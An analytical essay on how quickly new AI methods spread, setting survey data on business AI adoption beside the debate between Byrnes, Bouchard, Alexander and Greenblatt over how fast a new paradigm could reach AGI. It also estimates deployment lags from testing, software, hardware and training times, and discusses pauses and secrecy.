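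Whether a survey counts firms or workers also matters, because most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Firms expected overall use to reach 22% within six months, and it was 21.8% in late July 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Employees may use a chatbot without the person who answers the Census survey knowing.

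Surveys of executives give the highest adoption figures. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years.

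Even scientists often use old models. Computer science papers that use large pretrained models rely on ones that are 4.9 years old on average, according to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), and the most popular is an image network from 2015. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) finds that the use of a language model in research papers peaks about 43 months after its release. Newer models seem to peak sooner, but the bias that also affects Muon could explain some of this, since a recent model has not had time to peak late.

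None of these figures measures how fast developers change their methods. The Census figure records whether a firm uses AI, so a law firm that has paid for ChatGPT since 2023 would have counted as a user throughout, even though OpenAI added reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. The slow growth in business use reflects decisions by millions of firms, while a few companies decide which methods go into the leading models.

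## How fast a future method could be deployed

Forecasts of how long the next conceptual breakthrough will take to have a large effect range from a few weeks to several decades. The forecasters mostly agree about the history but disagree about how much compute and further research a new method will need. They also often measure between different dates.

### Why the next method might spread quickly

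Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a new method could skip the years of scaling up that the transformer needed, because developers now have the computers. He says that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading developer willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

The available estimates support his claim about compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, mostly in 2022. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's H100 chip at roughly 10^15 operations a second and assumes that a training run uses 30% of that. At that rate, xAI's Colossus cluster, which opened in 2024 with more than 100,000 H100s, could repeat GPT-4's training computation in about eight days.

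A new method would not run that efficiently at first. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that engineers could make a careless early version of a method perhaps 20 times faster, and that a threefold gain might still be left to make many months later. At a twentieth of the speed, the eight-day run would take about five months. Alexander's argument covers the wait for chips, but not the time developers would need to learn to use them well.

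Byrnes is much bolder in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects a brain-like method to need only about a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. That would be around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take eleven weeks on ten H100s or two weeks on 55. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to train such a system.

He also thinks the new method will need little further research. He guesses that once it does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, it will take 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, so he puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant to AGI" and superintelligence at two years at most. He says a single training run might be enough to get from one to the other.

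Byrnes's main reason is that language models get their abilities by imitating human text. This makes them useful early but, in his view, keeps them near the limits of what people already know. A brain-like system would work things out from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Bringing such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and little more is needed to take it far beyond that. Until the method was nearly finished, it would do nothing that language models couldn't already do, and few people would notice it.

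However, the two years start only once a new method looks relevant, and Byrnes says it will need a lot of work to look relevant at all. He guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, so a method could spend fifteen years in obscure papers and still fit his forecast.

### Seven years from conception to AGI

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that matches people in reliability, adaptability and creativity, and learns from as few examples as they do. Most of the post argues that language models won't reach AGI, but Bouchard adds that even if someone found a better paradigm soon, it would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to working AGI in seven years.

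Byrnes replied by imagining someone in 2018 who predicted that an approach known from a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers within seven years, and that its systems would go from failing a school science test to solving unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote that this happened even though most people would have called it extremely unlikely. He suggested starting from even odds that a new paradigm would take seven years or less to reach AGI.

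Bouchard answered that language models had still not become AGI after those seven years. People who think they will become AGI usually expect that to take another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. The objection is good because Byrnes himself doubts that language models will ever become AGI. His example shows that a new approach can improve extremely fast, but not that one can reach AGI in seven years.

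Bouchard's slower example is deep learning, with a count of 41 years from the invention of backpropagation in 1970 to AlexNet, which Bouchard dates to 2011 (AlexNet's contest was in 2012). Another obstacle is funding, which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said is hard to get for fundamental AI research. A less famous researcher with a stranger idea would presumably find it even harder to get. Yann LeCun said in 2024 that his plan, published in 2022, would take "at least a decade and probably much more" to reach human-level AI.

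When Byrnes pressed for the reasoning behind such a low probability, Bouchard said it was an intuition from watching the field. The 41 years support it only weakly, because researchers spent nearly all of that time without the chips and labelled images they needed, and a new method might not lack either. The funding argument is stronger, though investors have since given LeCun's company about a billion dollars. Each side relies on a single case, and the answer depends on which case is chosen. A probability below 10% seems too confident on this evidence, but even odds have little support either.

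They also disagreed about when to start counting. Byrnes rejected 2022 as the start for LeCun's plan because he cares about how much warning people will get. He counts from when a method becomes impressive enough to worry people, and he again guessed 0 to 2 years from that point. Suppose someone publishes the key paper in 2027, the method first looks impressive in 2037, and AGI arrives in 2039. AGI would then come twelve years after the method was conceived, as Bouchard would expect, but only two years after it first looked impressive, which fits Byrnes's guess.

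### How much of today's software would carry over

Byrnes thinks the next paradigm could move faster than language models did, because researchers now have more compute, better software and many more experts in running large training jobs. Bouchard pointed out that PyTorch was available before the first GPT. Byrnes replied that the tools have improved a lot since then. A feature added to PyTorch in 2023 can make programs run up to twice as fast, and there is now mature software for splitting a training run across machines, saving its progress and monitoring it.

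The commenter titotal objected that engineers had tuned most of this for current methods. By the same reasoning, titotal argued, someone in 2020 might have expected years of work on Google searches to make data handling for language models almost instant. Byrnes agreed that only some of the tools would carry over, but said those would still save time. He gave the examples of Docker and Kubernetes, which package programs and run them across many computers. Engineers developed them for cloud computing, and deep learning researchers later benefited. Bouchard agreed about general-purpose tools like these, but doubted that PyTorch would help much with ideas outside deep learning.

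By the end, the two nearly agreed that how fast a new method can be deployed depends on how much it resembles the old one. Recent history fits this. Developers of hybrid models could reuse much of the software written for transformers, while capsule networks ran badly because existing kernels did not suit them.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most detailed case against Byrnes's two-year figure in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. Greenblatt expects incomplete versions of the new method to arrive first. Developers could combine these with language models, so progress would look more like a bend in the existing trend than a sudden jump. He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of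 research.

Greenblatt also expects the new method to work first on very large computing clusters. He predicts that someone will use one to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

He uses AlphaZero to show how much extra compute the later stages might need. He places a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. Crossing that gap of 5.5 would take AlphaZero's method roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that is already level with top human experts, he expects each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. If that rate held across the whole gap and nothing improved except compute, the increase would be:

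*10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times*

Such an increase could take days or years, depending on how much compute the method uses at first. A group with ten H100s could rent 3,000 from cloud companies at short notice. A developer already using the largest data centre in the world would have to wait for bigger ones to be built. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace a 300-fold increase takes almost five years. Byrnes's forecast therefore depends heavily on his low estimate of the compute required, which he does not defend in the essay.

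Byrnes replied that a partly working version could do only what language models already can, so people would not count it as progress. He also doubted that adding imitation would help, because someone who automatically repeated a puzzling remark would learn less than someone who asked what it meant. Greenblatt thought developers would find some way to use human data anyway, because it would give them results earlier.

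Another commenter supported Greenblatt by arguing that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. On this view, there might be twenty such parts to discover one by one. Someone else replied that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

Greenblatt's view fits the recent history of AI better. Developers applied reinforcement learning for reasoning to pretrained models, and they added running-summary layers to leading models alongside full attention. But those methods were all closely related to earlier ones, and Byrnes is predicting a method that is not.

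### Adoption and human-level AI are separate questions

The transformer took 12 months to reach frontier models. Nine years after its invention, people still dispute whether models based on it can become AGI. A method can therefore be adopted quickly and still take very long to lead to human-level AI, or never lead to it.

Alexander's point about compute is mainly about adoption, although he uses it in an argument about AGI. Bouchard's seven-year figure is only about AGI, so it could be right even if every leading chatbot used a new method a year after its invention. Byrnes thinks developers probably won't release the new kind of AI before it becomes superintelligent. He argues that they would need little money for compute, so they would be under less pressure to earn revenue, and that their engineers could achieve more by improving the method than by turning it into a product.

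### Adding up the delays

Adoption is the easier of the two to estimate, because there are past cases to draw on. For a method that has already beaten the established one on an accepted test, the remaining lag is roughly:

*lag = testing at scale + rebuilding software + obtaining hardware + training and release*

The result covers the time from a method's demonstration to its adoption in frontier models. Large developers now release their main models to millions of people, so mass use would usually follow at once.

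Testing the Muon optimizer at scale took about four months, from its first record in October 2024 to Moonshot's version for larger models. A new kind of layer usually takes longer to test, because some weaknesses appear only in large models, as MiniMax found with its first hybrid. Gundlach and colleagues warned that small tests can also miss gains that grow with scale.

A new optimizer needs almost no new software for serving, but a hybrid model needs more. After the vLLM library first supported Qwen's hybrid model, it took up to ten months to add prefix caching, speculative decoding and the use of separate chips for reading prompts and generating text. AI systems that write kernels could shorten this delay.

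Moonshot released Kimi K2 five months after it published its version of Muon, and OpenAI took about ten months to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. A change to the last stages of training can be deployed faster, because developers can apply it to a finished model.

The time needed to get hardware varies most. Epoch AI estimated how long each option for getting more compute takes, and how much a developer must be spending on compute before that option becomes necessary.

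| Step | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

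Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, but individual projects vary a lot. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four to five years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

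Some of these figures may be optimistic. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and records the earliest date it expects a site to have reached each milestone. Crusoe, which is building a campus in Abilene, Texas, aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All the Data Centers*, a critic's account that relies on unnamed sources, claims that after nearly two years the campus had two working buildings with about 103 megawatts of computing equipment each, and a third with hardly any equipment.

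A method can avoid most of these delays only if it runs on existing chips. Epoch AI's estimates don't include the time to design new chips, which Hooker estimated in 2020 at two to three years. Adding six months to buy the chips and install them in existing data centres gives a total of 30 to 42 months.

The next table adds up the four delays, in months, for three hypothetical methods. The figures are illustrative, and many are rough judgements based on only a few cases.

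| Delay | Changed training recipe | New layer on existing chips | Method that needs new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at scale | 2–6 | 3–9 | 6–12 |
| Rebuilding software | 0–2 | 2–10 | 6–12 |
| Obtaining hardware | 0 | 0–6 | 30–42 |
| Training and release | 3–10 | 4–10 | 4–10 |
| Total | 5–18 | 9–35 | 46–76 |

Muon took nine months, which is within the first range, though some of the numbers behind that range came from Muon itself. Tencent adopted a hybrid about eight months after Nvidia's test, slightly faster than the second range. Mixture of experts took 37 months from Google's *Switch Transformers* paper to its first confirmed use in a leading model, slightly longer than that range. The third column has no comparable case because no leading developer has yet waited for a new chip before adopting a new method.

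Adding up the time for each job overstates the lag when two jobs can overlap. If programmers write the software while engineers design the chip, the third total falls to between 40 and 64 months. But if existing factories can't make the chip, building a new one would alone take four to five years.

The estimate also leaves out the time between a method's invention and its demonstration, which was decades for backpropagation. It assumes that a leading developer wants the method, which Alexander thinks is unlikely while more compute still improves the old one. For the first two kinds of method, he is right that hardware is no longer the main obstacle, but testing, software and training could still take a year or more.

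### What would favour each side

Alexander's view would gain support if a leading developer used a method unlike attention in its main model within a year of the method being demonstrated. MiniMax's M3 and Moonshot's K3 are only weak evidence for this view, because both keep much of the transformer's design.

Byrnes's forecast would gain support if a system trained on a handful of chips did something language models cannot, then improved enormously with little further work. Until that happens, his forecast is hard to distinguish from Bouchard's, because Byrnes and Bouchard both expect today's alternatives to language models to look unimpressive. Greenblatt's view is easier to test early. If he is right, parts of a new method should start to improve language models while the method is still crude, the best results should need very large clusters, and AI should take years to go from average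 human ability to surpassing the best experts.

Bouchard's forecast can be checked in 2029, seven years after LeCun and Sutton both published their research plans. If either plan has produced AGI by then, Bouchard was far too confident. If neither has, that will be only weak evidence for Bouchard, because most research plans fail, however quickly the successful ones progress. A better measure would be the share of unusual ideas that get a proper large-scale test within seven years of publication. A very low share would suggest that scarce funding holds new methods back.

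### Pauses and secrecy

A pause in training lengthens the lag only if it delays a step that the rest of the work depends on. Suppose a developer stops all large training runs for three months. If it was halfway through training the model that uses the new method, the pause will delay the release by three months. If it was still waiting for a new chip, the pause may make no difference. A pause between training and release delays mass use, but the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

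Stopping research without limiting compute may be less effective than it seems, because existing methods can become more valuable as developers buy more chips. Forethought treats the history of scale-dependent gains as moderate evidence that such limits on research would be ineffective.

Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead and keep its algorithm secret. The group could then use its lead to test each version carefully. He expects this to gain months at best, because once others learned how the method worked, they could easily copy it.

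Secrecy can also make the recorded lag too short or too long. Suppose a company invents a method in January 2028 and announces it in September 2029, on the day it releases a model that uses it. The public record will show no lag, although the real one was twenty months. If the company instead releases the model without explaining how it works, outsiders may date frontier adoption from a rival's paper years later, and the lag will look longer than it was. Something like this may have happened with mixture of experts and GPT-4.
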